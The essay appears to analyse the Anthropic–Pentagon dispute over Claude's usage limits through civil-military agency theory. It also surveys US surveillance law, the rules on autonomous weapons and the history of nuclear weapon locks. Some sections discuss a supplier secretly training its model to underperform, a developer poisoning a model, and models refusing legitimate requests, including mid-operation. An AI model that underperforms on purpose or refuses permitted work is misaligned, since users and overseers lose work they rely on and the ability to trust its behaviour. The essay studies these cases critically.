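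Economists tend to assume that a principal who catches a shirker will punish him, but Feaver did not, because a popular general can be hard to punish. According to Owens, Feaver thought that President Truman's dismissal of Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War taught a generation of officers to expect punishment, and that officers expected less of it under President Clinton. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who blocked Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly and still served out his term.

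### The theory in invented numbers

A simplified version of the theory fits on one line. An agent works when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the principal detects shirking, F is the penalty, and G is what the agent gains by shirking. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a colonel is ordered to replace his patrol planes with drones that he distrusts. Delay is worth 20 points to him, and a ruined career would be a loss of 100. If the Secretary has a 10% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is 10 points, so the colonel delays. Monthly progress reports raise the chance to 30% and the expected penalty to 30 points, so he carries out the order. Then he makes powerful friends in Congress and estimates that a Secretary who caught him would dare to punish him only half the time. That lowers the expected penalty to 15 points, so he delays again.

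Suppose a company has signed an "any lawful use" contract, but its engineers object to one of those uses. The company could secretly train its model to do that work badly. This would keep engineers who might otherwise resign, which is worth $30 million to the company. If the Pentagon found out, the company would lose $100 million in business. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company cheats. If better testing raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss rises to $50 million and the company complies.

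But dependence on a supplier can cancel out the benefit of watching it closely. Suppose the Pentagon has no replacement for the model and would have to keep paying for it for another year. The real penalty might then be only $40 million, so even with the better testing, the expected loss falls back to $20 million and the company cheats again.

The formula does not apply to a supplier that announces its limit and refuses to sign a contract without it, because such a supplier hides nothing and is certain to lose the sale. Anthropic stated its limits openly and lost the Pentagon's business. A company that cared about its limits but not about honesty would have accepted Hegseth's clause and secretly underperformed.

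Michael could answer that the refusal showed how much the company values its limits. Its G in the formula is large, so an ordinary penalty might not stop it from hiding a limit in a later model. That justifies more rigorous testing, but not an extreme penalty for open refusal, which would not make hidden limits easier to find. Some suppliers would respond to such a penalty by dropping their limits, but those with strong convictions would have more reason to conceal them.

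### Four kinds of refusal

Feaver applied his theory only to militaries that accept their role as agents, including the civilians' right to punish them. *Agency Theory* argues instead that the theory works wherever two parties each try to get their way. Applied that broadly, the theory covers any supplier, but it then describes bargaining rather than disobedience.

An officer agrees on joining to obey practically every lawful order, while a supplier agrees only to do the work in its contract. This difference also affects what each may say publicly. Michael's memorandum complained of Anthropic's hostility in the press. A general who campaigned against the Secretary in the newspapers would be shirking, but a company that criticizes a customer is not shirking unless it has promised to keep quiet.

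**A limit disclosed before signing** is not shirking, because the Pentagon never delegated the forbidden uses to the supplier. Disclosure also reduces what economists call adverse selection, the risk of hiring an agent whose real aims are hidden. Anthropic's two limits were disclosed before signing. Officials could read them and had the right to accept them, even if doing so was a mistake.

Anthropic's refusal of the new clause in February belongs in the same category, because a supplier that declines a further task has not abandoned the old one. In a January 15 email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei said the limits came from knowledge of the models, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. A general could give the same advice but would then have to carry out whatever the Secretary decided, whereas Anthropic was free to leave.

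The argument weakens if officials had no real alternative when they signed. A supplier that knows it has no competitors can write public policy into its terms, and the buyer's consent then means less. An honest refusal is still not disobedience, but the seller comes closer to being the rival decision-maker that AFPI describes.

**A limit added after the military depends on the product** is usually shirking. The supplier accepted a task and withdrew part of it when the buyer was least able to object. A clause allowing the supplier to change its usage policy might make this legal, but the change would still take a decision away from officials and so fail to meet Feaver's relational goal. The exception is a newly discovered defect. If a supplier learns that its model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, it should warn the military at once, and the military should decide whether to keep using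 the model.

Vague limits can have the same effect even if their wording never changes. *Principled Agents* (2017), an extension of Feaver's theory, argues that the four American armed services interpret ambiguous policy through their own cultures. A company would probably do the same with a phrase such as "lethal autonomous warfare." If Anthropic's staff could decide during a war that the phrase covered a system the Pentagon had been using for months, the military would in effect face a new limit. Anthropic is more vulnerable to this objection than to one about how old its terms are. It could have met the objection by listing examples in the contract and letting the department's lawyers decide the doubtful cases.

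**A limit the buyer cannot detect** is the clearest case of shirking, because officials may send troops to rely on an option that does not exist. A good motive does not excuse this. Feaver's objection to "enlightened shirking" also applies to a supplier that secretly protects the public from a bad policy. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael worried about a rogue developer who might "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose. Such a developer would deceive the company as well as the Pentagon, so the company might be guilty only of poor supervision.

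An accidental limit is a separate case because it is a failure of competence. When Claude refused questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the product failed to do its job, and nobody at Anthropic was pursuing a goal of their own. The same failure would endanger soldiers as much as a deliberate refusal would, but the remedy is to repair the product and test it better, not to punish the supplier.

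**The possibility of a refusal in the middle of an operation** alarmed the Pentagon most. Michael recalled asking himself after the Maduro raid, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. Whether such a refusal is shirking depends on its cause. It isn't shirking if the model refuses a request that the contract plainly excluded, because the department never bought that use. Nor is it shirking if the refusal results from training that the supplier disclosed and the department tested, because officials accepted the risk, perhaps unwisely. But a supplier that switches off a service it had promised, or tightens a filter while troops depend on the model, is shirking in the most harmful way, because any penalty comes after the mission has failed.

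SpaceX's decisions about its Starlink satellite service in Ukraine raise this problem in practice. Anthropic's contract terms could not have raised it, because they gave the company no way to interrupt anything. The telephone call that Michael described would have come closer, because a commander waiting for an executive's permission is in effect refused until the executive answers.

### Dependence on a few experts

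Contractors have weakened the Pentagon's control without refusing anything. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, give the example of Future Combat Systems, a US Army program to build teams of networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army treated its main contractor, Boeing, almost as a partner, and Pentagon leaders had serious trouble overseeing the work, partly because the government had fewer skilled people. The program was restructured several times and then cancelled. Boeing had raised no moral objection, so an "any lawful use" clause would not have helped the Pentagon, which struggled to judge what it was buying.

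Johansen and Kruck explain such failures by a trade-off. Governments want private experts to be as capable as possible and also want to control them, but tight control drives out some of the independence that makes the experts useful. They trace American policy on autonomous weapons through four periods:

- In the 1990s the government built up expertise jointly with companies.
- From the 2000s to the mid-2010s it mostly let companies regulate themselves.
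- In the later 2010s it tried to build its own capacity, and struggled to compete with companies for talent.
- In the early 2020s it bought heavily from companies and imposed stricter rules on them.

They expect strict rules when technology is changing fast and rivalry with other powers is intense. Hegseth's January memorandum, in which the rule is a contract clause, fits that expectation. They also doubt that strict rules will last, because each arrangement has produced the complaints that led to the next. Four periods in one country are weak evidence for a general theory, though the Pentagon's loss of Claude is the kind of drawback they describe.

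They also define control more broadly than Feaver does. In their view, a state loses control if companies make too little effort, develop or use technology in ways the state does not want, or decline to develop technology that it does want. By this definition, Anthropic's refusal was a failure of state control, even though it was not disobedience. That seems right, and it affects the remedy. A government can punish an agent who breaks a promise, but if a company refuses to sell, the government needs another supplier or a product of its own.

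Finding another seller can be slow. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that agencies already use. Programmers have also used Claude to write software, and nobody can reliably identify that code afterwards, which makes a complete ban hard to enforce. But the code keeps working if Anthropic withdraws, so it gives the company little power over the military.

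Goodwin and Salem compare this dependence with earlier outsourcing. They argue that Blackwater, the private security company that the United States used in Iraq, worked within fairly defined limits, while agencies buy AI to supply intelligence in general and are tempted to delegate more and more to it. They want the government to build its own models, with career civil servants who can spot unlawful conduct and report it to Congress. They are right that a company's scruples are weak protection for the public, but they go too far in claiming that only Anthropic's resolve kept the Pentagon from using AI to run an attack from start to finish. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon had such a plan.

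In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), the law professor Rosa Brooks (not Risa Brooks, who criticized Huntington) doubts the framework that Feaver shares with his rivals. She argues that scholars of civil-military relations have assumed that only the military holds the tools of mass coercion, while AI, cyberattacks and disinformation now give such tools to private groups and even individuals. If she is right, a large AI company could one day threaten elected government without disobeying any order. In this dispute, though, Anthropic used only its power to withhold its product, and the extent of that power depends on how badly the Pentagon needed the product.

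### Switching time, equal suppliers and audits

By replacing Claude, the Pentagon has learned, more or less by accident, how much it needed the model. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael conceded in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the department's quarrel with Anthropic. He said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven, Palantir's system for sorting and analyzing intelligence, had moved months before. The department stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report cited by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It missed its target of the end of August because Claude was in too many systems.

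The whole change took a little over seven months, during a war. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Sankar and Michael both had an interest in saying it went smoothly. If they are right, Anthropic never held much of a veto, because the Pentagon could replace Claude without harm as long as Claude kept running in the meantime. An abrupt withdrawal in March might have gone very differently.

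A refusal therefore works as a veto only until the military can switch suppliers. If switching takes seven months and a supplier can withdraw on one month's notice, the military is without a replacement for six months. If the contract requires nine months' notice, the military has time to finish switching before the supplier withdraws. A negotiator who feared that a supplier would change its mind could ask for that much notice without asking the supplier to accept every lawful use.

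The number of equal suppliers matters too, but counting companies can overstate a commander's choice. Ten suppliers with the same limit give no more choice than one, and a supplier whose model does the job badly adds little. According to Ma, Michael said on a podcast in March that he wanted all of the companies on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Users' preferences are some evidence that the Pentagon now has equal suppliers to choose from. Scores for each model on the same classified tasks would be better evidence, but the department has published none.

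Audit rights matter most for hidden limits. The Pentagon already tests each version's answers, which can show that a model fails at a task but not whether its maker intended the failure. A stronger right would let cleared auditors read the supplier's records of what it trained the model to refuse and question the engineers who trained it. Suppliers would resist because those records contain trade secrets, but an audit could clear an honest supplier of suspicion. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk and was still auditing the company's access to the models three weeks later.

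## What existing law permits in surveillance and autonomous targeting

If a supplier accepts the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit on what the department does with the supplier's model. The law bans some kinds of mass surveillance of Americans but probably not the kind Amodei described, and no American law bans autonomous weapons as such. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, would therefore probably have ruled out uses that the law permits.

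### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. An agency that wants to read someone's emails or search a house inside the United States normally needs a warrant, which a judge grants if there is probable cause. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover some information that people share with a business, such as bank records or the numbers they dial.

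In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to extend that rule to phone location records. Police had obtained records of the towers that a suspect's phone had connected to, and the Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search that required a warrant. Its reasons were largely about scale, because a phone company's database covers everyone and lets police reconstruct a person's past movements with almost no effort.

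In *Carpenter*, the police had made the phone company hand over location records. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar information. *Chatrie*, which the Court agreed in January 2026 to hear, involves data that police obtained from Google with a warrant, so it doesn't raise the question of purchases either.

Pentagon intelligence officials hold that they may buy what any member of the public could buy, according to the ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the two civil liberties groups filed along with a brief supporting Anthropic. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. The agency kept the data in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval, and called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision.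 Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Five parts of the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), have bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit.

The agencies' best argument is that it would be odd to forbid the American government to buy data that an advertiser or a foreign spy service can buy. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what phone and email companies may give the government, but the ACLU and CDT point out that it does not cover data brokers, which barely existed when Congress passed it.

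### Foreign intelligence law since June 2026

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers wiretaps and similar surveillance for intelligence purposes. The government must normally persuade a special court, which meets in secret, that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual court orders when the target is a foreigner abroad. Agencies could require American phone and internet companies to hand over that person's communications under procedures that the court approved once a year.

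Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, because Congress could not agree on how to renew it. Surveillance continued because existing court authorizations remain valid until they expire, and the court reportedly approved the latest one in March for a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, therefore lists the fear that surveillance would "go dark" as a myth. After March 2027, the government would generally need an order for each target. By mid-November, some members of Congress hoped to revive the program through the annual defence bill, Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026).

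The program also collects messages between Americans and its foreign targets, who numbered 349,823 in 2025. The FBI can search those messages for a particular American without a warrant. The FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The lapse also ended a requirement in the same part of the act that agencies get a court order before targeting an American overseas. Americans overseas now depend more heavily for protection on President Reagan's 1981 Executive Order 12333, which still requires the attorney general's approval for such targeting.

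That order governs most of the intelligence collection that FISA does not, especially collection abroad, and no court has to approve the collection. Americans' data often passes through other countries or sits on servers there, so the NSA gathers some of it too. Agencies may keep information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon's procedures, set out in a 2016 manual, allow its intelligence staff to collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of the department's functions. The manual's definition of publicly available includes anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase."

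Other laws restrict what the military may do at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it, and related rules keep soldiers from taking a direct part in searches and arrests. But courts have generally allowed the military to help police indirectly, and Congress lets it give them information it gathers in normal operations. These rules would seriously hinder a colonel who sent troops to arrest the people on a list, but they would do much less to stop a military intelligence agency from compiling the list for its own purposes.

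### Profiling a city, one step at a time

The analyst who wanted a profile of every resident of an American city could do most of the work without seeing a judge:

| Step | Does it need a warrant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy phone location records from a broker | No, in the Pentagon's view | *Carpenter* concerned records that police had demanded |
| Buy web-browsing records | No, in the Pentagon's view | The 1986 act does not cover brokers |
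| Add property, court and voter records | No | The public can generally consult or obtain them |
| Match each phone to a home and a name | Unsettled | The law mostly regulates how agencies get data, not how they analyze it |
| Make a phone company hand over a week of location records | Yes | *Carpenter* |
| Read the residents' emails | Yes, or a FISA order | Fourth Amendment and FISA |

The matching does the most harm to privacy because it puts names to anonymous phones, and the law restricts it least. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that agencies may keep on how citizens and permanent residents exercise First Amendment rights such as worship, but it has exceptions for law enforcement and for anything a statute authorizes. A residents' list that left out churches and political meetings would avoid much of the conflict with the Act.

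Opponents of such profiling have a decent constitutional argument. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had used aircraft to record movements across the city. The court reasoned that a few points from someone's location history can almost always identify that person. Its rulings bind federal trial courts in Virginia and Maryland, where the Pentagon and the NSA have their headquarters. But Baltimore's police had commissioned the recordings, while a broker's data is already on sale, and a judge could find that difference decisive.

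AI mostly changes how much human labor the matching takes. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, gives the example of an NSA linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such linguists are rare, so the agency would save their time for important targets. A model that handles every dialect at once removes that reason to be selective.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst needs four hours to assemble one person's profile. A million profiles would take 2,000 analysts a full year and, at $100,000 each, cost $200 million in pay. If a model could do each profile for ten cents, a million would cost $100,000, and profiling the whole American population of about 340 million would cost $34 million. Ordinary software could already match phones to addresses, but a language model can also read posts, court filings and other untidy text and summarize what they reveal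 about a person.

The limit of 2,000 analysts in practice protected people who were of no particular interest to the government, though no statute set it. In this sense, Amodei was right that the law has not caught up. *Carpenter* is the main exception, because the Court counted the ease of surveillance as a reason to require a warrant.

### Americans and everyone else

If the city were in another country, most of the steps that need a warrant at home would not need one. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreigner's property abroad from American searches. Executive Order 14086 gives foreigners some protection by restricting signals intelligence, but Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes those restrictions as self-imposed, and a president can withdraw them.

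Anthropic drew its limit in the same place, barring mass surveillance only "of Americans." Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, presume that the company would allow mass surveillance of other countries' citizens, and they call its limits quite minimal. If the objection to mass surveillance is that people who feel watched stop speaking freely, it applies in France as much as in Ohio. The limit makes more sense as a protection for American elections, because foreign citizens don't vote in them.

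Even on those terms, the policy's wording had gaps. A foreign student in Ohio has Fourth Amendment rights but is not ordinarily called an American, so the policy's phrase may not have covered that student, although Amodei's public phrase, "mass domestic surveillance," would. Anthropic also reportedly did not object to the Pentagon using Claude on material collected under FISA. The ACLU and CDT, which support Anthropic, acknowledge in a footnote that this material can include Americans' messages to foreign targets.

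### Who decides what is lawful

Lawyers inside the executive branch usually decide whether a national security program is lawful, and often nobody else can review their answer. An agency's own lawyers advise it, the Pentagon's general counsel can overrule them, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that agencies treat as binding. The heads of these offices are political appointees, and they can keep their national security opinions secret.

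After September 11, 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel secretly approved warrantless wiretapping by the NSA and torture of prisoners by the CIA. The public saw the reasoning only years later. The NSA also collected records of nearly every American phone call for close to a decade, under a law that let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials read "relevant" to include almost all calls, since some might prove useful later.

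FISA court judges repeatedly approved that reading after hearing only the government's arguments. The program's secrecy was as much of a problem as the lack of a judge. A regular appeals court rejected the reading in 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made the program public.

How often a court reviews surveillance depends on the method. The FISA court examines each application to wiretap someone in the United States, and it examined the Section 702 procedures once a year. No court has to approve purchases of data or collection abroad under Executive Order 12333. People who sue afterwards must show that the surveillance affected them, which they usually can't do if it is secret. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said that the Army's monitoring of civilian politics had chilled their speech. In 2013 it rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who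 could not prove that the government was intercepting their calls. Even if plaintiffs can show that they were affected, the government can argue that the case would expose state secrets.

The lapse of Section 702 shows how flexible "lawful" can be. The Congressional Research Service reports that six days before the lapse, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, that would authorize surveillance to fill the gap. An agency acting under such an order would call its surveillance lawful, even though a court might later disagree. A supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would be in a weak position to refuse.

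### The laws of war

The laws of war apply to every weapon, whether a person or a program selects the target. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and take feasible precautions. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. None of these rules bans autonomy. Paul Scharre argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that militaries need rules for AI because they want their weapons to work as intended, "not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical." Governments have debated a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. About 30 have called for a ban, which the United States does not support.

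Suppose a commander releases a drone that will search a square kilometre for an hour and attack any tank it finds. This would probably be lawful in an empty desert, but probably unlawful over a crowded town if the drone sometimes mistakes ambulances for tanks. Legality therefore depends partly on reliability, which is much the same concern that Amodei raised. If he is right that today's models cannot pick targets reliably, many uses of Claude in an autonomous weapon would already be illegal. But under the law, the commander and the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether a weapon is reliable enough for each use, whereas Anthropic made a single decision covering all uses.

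Lawyers also check whether new weapons are legal before anyone uses them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires this of countries that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon's own policy requires similar reviews, which it seldom publishes. A missile changes little after its review, but a supplier may replace a language model several times a year.

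A model that only recommends targets may not have to undergo weapons review, because it isn't a weapon. Dorsey and colleagues call for closer scrutiny of such systems, which they think shape officers' decisions in ways that are hard to audit later. This gap in review matters more for Claude than the rules on autonomous weapons do, since its known military uses are in planning and intelligence.

Courts rarely review decisions about targets. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government reportedly planned to kill. The judge held that the father had no standing and that the question belonged to the elected branches. An American drone strike killed al-Awlaki the next year.

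### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of such weapons, though news reports have often described the directive as a ban. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

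The commander with the drone has exercised human judgement by studying the area, setting the boundaries and deciding to launch. The drone may then choose its own targets. Anthropic's limit would have kept Claude out of that drone, so the limit and the directive differ in substance. The government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the setting.

Requiring a person's approval would not guarantee good judgement. In 2003 the Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft with people in the loop. CNAS notes that automation was part of the reason the operators did not understand what the system was doing.

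The directive is stricter about procedure. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and must test it again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. For systems that need senior review, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael) must all approve before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the first two must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition instead of Michael.

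Some weapons do not need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The laser in Michael's example of a base under attack by drones might have qualified if an operator could monitor and stop it. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would need none of these approvals. Such attacks can spread, as in 2017, when a Russian computer worm escaped its Ukrainian targets and, according to CNAS, did $10 billion of damage around the world.

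The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an "urgent military need." On its face, the waiver board that Hegseth ordered in January could set aside the rest of the directive, which is not a statute.

The department's leaders can also rewrite the directive. A deputy secretary issued the original, and the last known revision, from January 2023, was still in force in March 2026. In June, Trump ordered an update with a September deadline. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still urging an update in July, and the department does not appear to have published a new version since. Congress is notified of waivers and revisions but does not vote on them.

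### Does the Pentagon already forbid what Anthropic feared?

Michael had good grounds for replying that existing law and policy were enough. The Pentagon may not tap Americans' phones at home without a court order, use soldiers as police without legal authority, or use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Repeating those prohibitions in a supplier's contract would add little and would give the two sides a reason to argue about wording.

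But the reply fails on the examples Amodei gave. He worried about purchased records, and the department's own lawyers think it may buy them without a warrant. He wanted people to take part in selecting and engaging targets, but the directive allows weapons that do both on their own. Michael could fairly say that a careful review of weapons is better than a flat ban, but a deputy secretary can waive the review, so it does not forbid anything.

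If the department believed the law already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, promising not to do it would have barely restricted the department further. It could object that a supplier might then try to interpret the promise. But it accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data, which is stricter than the law as the department reads it.

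## Locks that governments put on their own nuclear weapons

A contract clause or a department directive works only if people follow it. In the early 1960s the US government wanted a stronger safeguard for the nuclear weapons it kept in Europe, so it began fitting them with permissive action links, coded locks that keep anyone from arming a weapon without a code released by higher authority. These locks strengthened civilian control, so limits built into a weapon do not always take power away from elected leaders.

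### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use, because an enemy who expects it to fail has a reason to strike first. It must also never go off by accident or without a valid order, since a single explosion could start a nuclear war. Peter Feaver, who studied this problem for years before he wrote about working and shirking, calls it the always/never dilemma. As he told the Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), a measure that helps with "always" can make "never" harder to achieve, and vice versa.

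Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the army keeps nuclear shells at 100 sites, and only one headquarters has the code to unlock them. Suppose also that an enemy has a 10% chance of destroying the headquarters or its radio links before the code goes out, which would leave every site unable to fire when ordered. The army can remove that risk by giving the code to an officer at every site, but then 100 officers can fire without permission. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, there is about a 1% chance that at least one will.

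Which risk is worse depends on how likely war seems and how far leaders trust their officers, so engineers cannot settle the question. In *Guarding the Guardians*, a history of who has controlled American nuclear weapons since 1945, Feaver (1992) argued that such choices blur the line Huntington drew between civilian policy and military operations. The rules for storing and arming a shell can determine whether a colonel is able to start a nuclear war, even though they look like a matter for officers. In Feaver's view, civilian leaders get to decide where the new line runs.

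### How the lock works

American designers settled on a rule that Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* summarizes as "authorization, environment, intent." The President or a lawful successor must have authorized the weapon's use. The weapon must detect the conditions it would meet in real use, such as the free fall of a missile warhead, so that it does not explode if someone drops it. The officer in charge must give an unmistakable command to use it. The permissive action link enforces the authorization requirement.

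When a headquarters sends an order to fire, it sends the code too. The crew enters the code through a device plugged into the weapon or, on some aircraft, from the cockpit. The weapon stays inert until the correct code closes a switch inside it, and then the crew can arm it. Some early bombs had a mechanical combination lock covering the socket for an arming plug. Others had an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, and later models use six or twelve digits.

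A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would find it within about 28 hours. Later locks therefore limit the number of tries. If a weapon with a six-digit code disabled itself after five wrong entries, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be 5 in a million.

A thief could also ignore the code and try to wire around the lock. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a history that Feaver (1987) edited with Peter Stein, describes how scientists at the Livermore laboratory dealt with this from 1961. They designed a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than trying to make the lock indestructible, and by 1964 they had shown that this worked. A weapon disabled in this way has to go back to the factory.

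Newer locks accept several codes, so a commander can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Other codes relock a weapon or test it. Much of the design is still secret. After years of research, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin admitted in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) that he knew nothing definite about how the locks work inside.

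### American bombs on allied runways

The United States began putting locks on its nuclear weapons because it was worried about its allies. By 1960 it had placed weapons with the forces of several NATO countries, although American law required it to keep possession of them. That winter, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory.

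Anderson's chapter quotes an account of what they found in Germany and Turkey. A fully armed aircraft stood ready on a runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. At the German airfield, someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

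Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, later called this "just a token custody," according to the transcript of a secret committee session (1962). He recalled that Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, in case someone seized the weapons or there was a "Colonel's Revolt." The weapons laboratories started work on it soon after the trip.

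*Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, an official survey from April 1962, found that little had changed at some air bases. The American custodians there did not control who entered the fenced areas where the armed aircraft and missiles stood. Allied personnel worked so closely with the weapons that they helped enforce the rule against being alone with one, even on Americans.

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending more nuclear weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. By May 1, 1962, Kennedy had decided to resume sending them, and officials explained the decision to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that day (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962).

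### Kennedy's order and the generals' objections

Five weeks later Kennedy signed the order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It committed the government to buy locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those in the hands of American troops. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed what such a lock might achieve, from the easiest aim to the hardest:

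- stop one deranged person from using a weapon
- satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
- make the weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. He did not think it could yet stop an organized group that had captured a weapon. So from the start, the White House meant the locks to restrain American officers as well as foreign ones.

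Bellovin writes that the armed forces resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the locks were useful in some places but warned the committee that a device rushed into service could leave the country "disarmed in effect." He described a situation in which American troops could not use their weapons because a nuclear explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the code. The fear was reasonable, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

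Holifield agreed with part of this. His committee had wanted locks on weapons that foreigners might seize, and he thought the White House had gone too far in extending them to American ships. The elected officials who had asked for the locks therefore disagreed with the president about which weapons should have them, and they argued about it over an appropriation of about $23 million.

Wiesner's memorandum contained an answer to Lemnitzer. Any level of command could hold the code, and in a severe crisis the President could release it to the American custodian beside each weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock. The lock let the President choose between "always" and "never" and change that choice from day to day.

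According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then station tactical weapons near the front without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them. In March 1963 the government gave the project the highest national priority, but installation took many years. When Greece and Turkey were in conflict in 1974, some of the American weapons in the region had no locks. In 1981 about half the locks were still mechanical combination locks.

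### The Minuteman codes

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. These had a separate safeguard and would accept a launch command only if the eight-digit code on a panel in the underground launch centre was correct. Bruce Blair, a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. He believed the Air Force had chosen the zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one.

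Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether this was true. The Air Force replied that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 technical manual includes a picture of the panel with its eight wheels at zero and an instruction for crews to keep them there "under normal conditions."

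That phrase leaves open the possibility that crews dialled in a different code for a launch, which is not a normal condition. But Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering a new code until the 1978 edition. He also quotes the official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, on its 1977 effort to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centres. Crews would then receive the code only as part of a launch order.

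Blair is very probably right on the main point, that before 1977 a crew had every code it needed. It hardly matters whether the digits were zeros. The change came about because the command wanted to save money by having fewer crews. This meant longer hours, so the command let one officer sleep while the other kept watch, and it needed a real lock to make up for the sleeping officer.

In his Senate testimony, Feaver described a "paradox of control" that fits this case. People find ways around restrictions that seem to stop them from doing their jobs, and the leaders who imposed the restrictions may not know. A coded lock gives no protection if everyone knows the code. Feaver thinks the rules for handling codes matter more than the lock itself, and that the people who follow those rules matter most.

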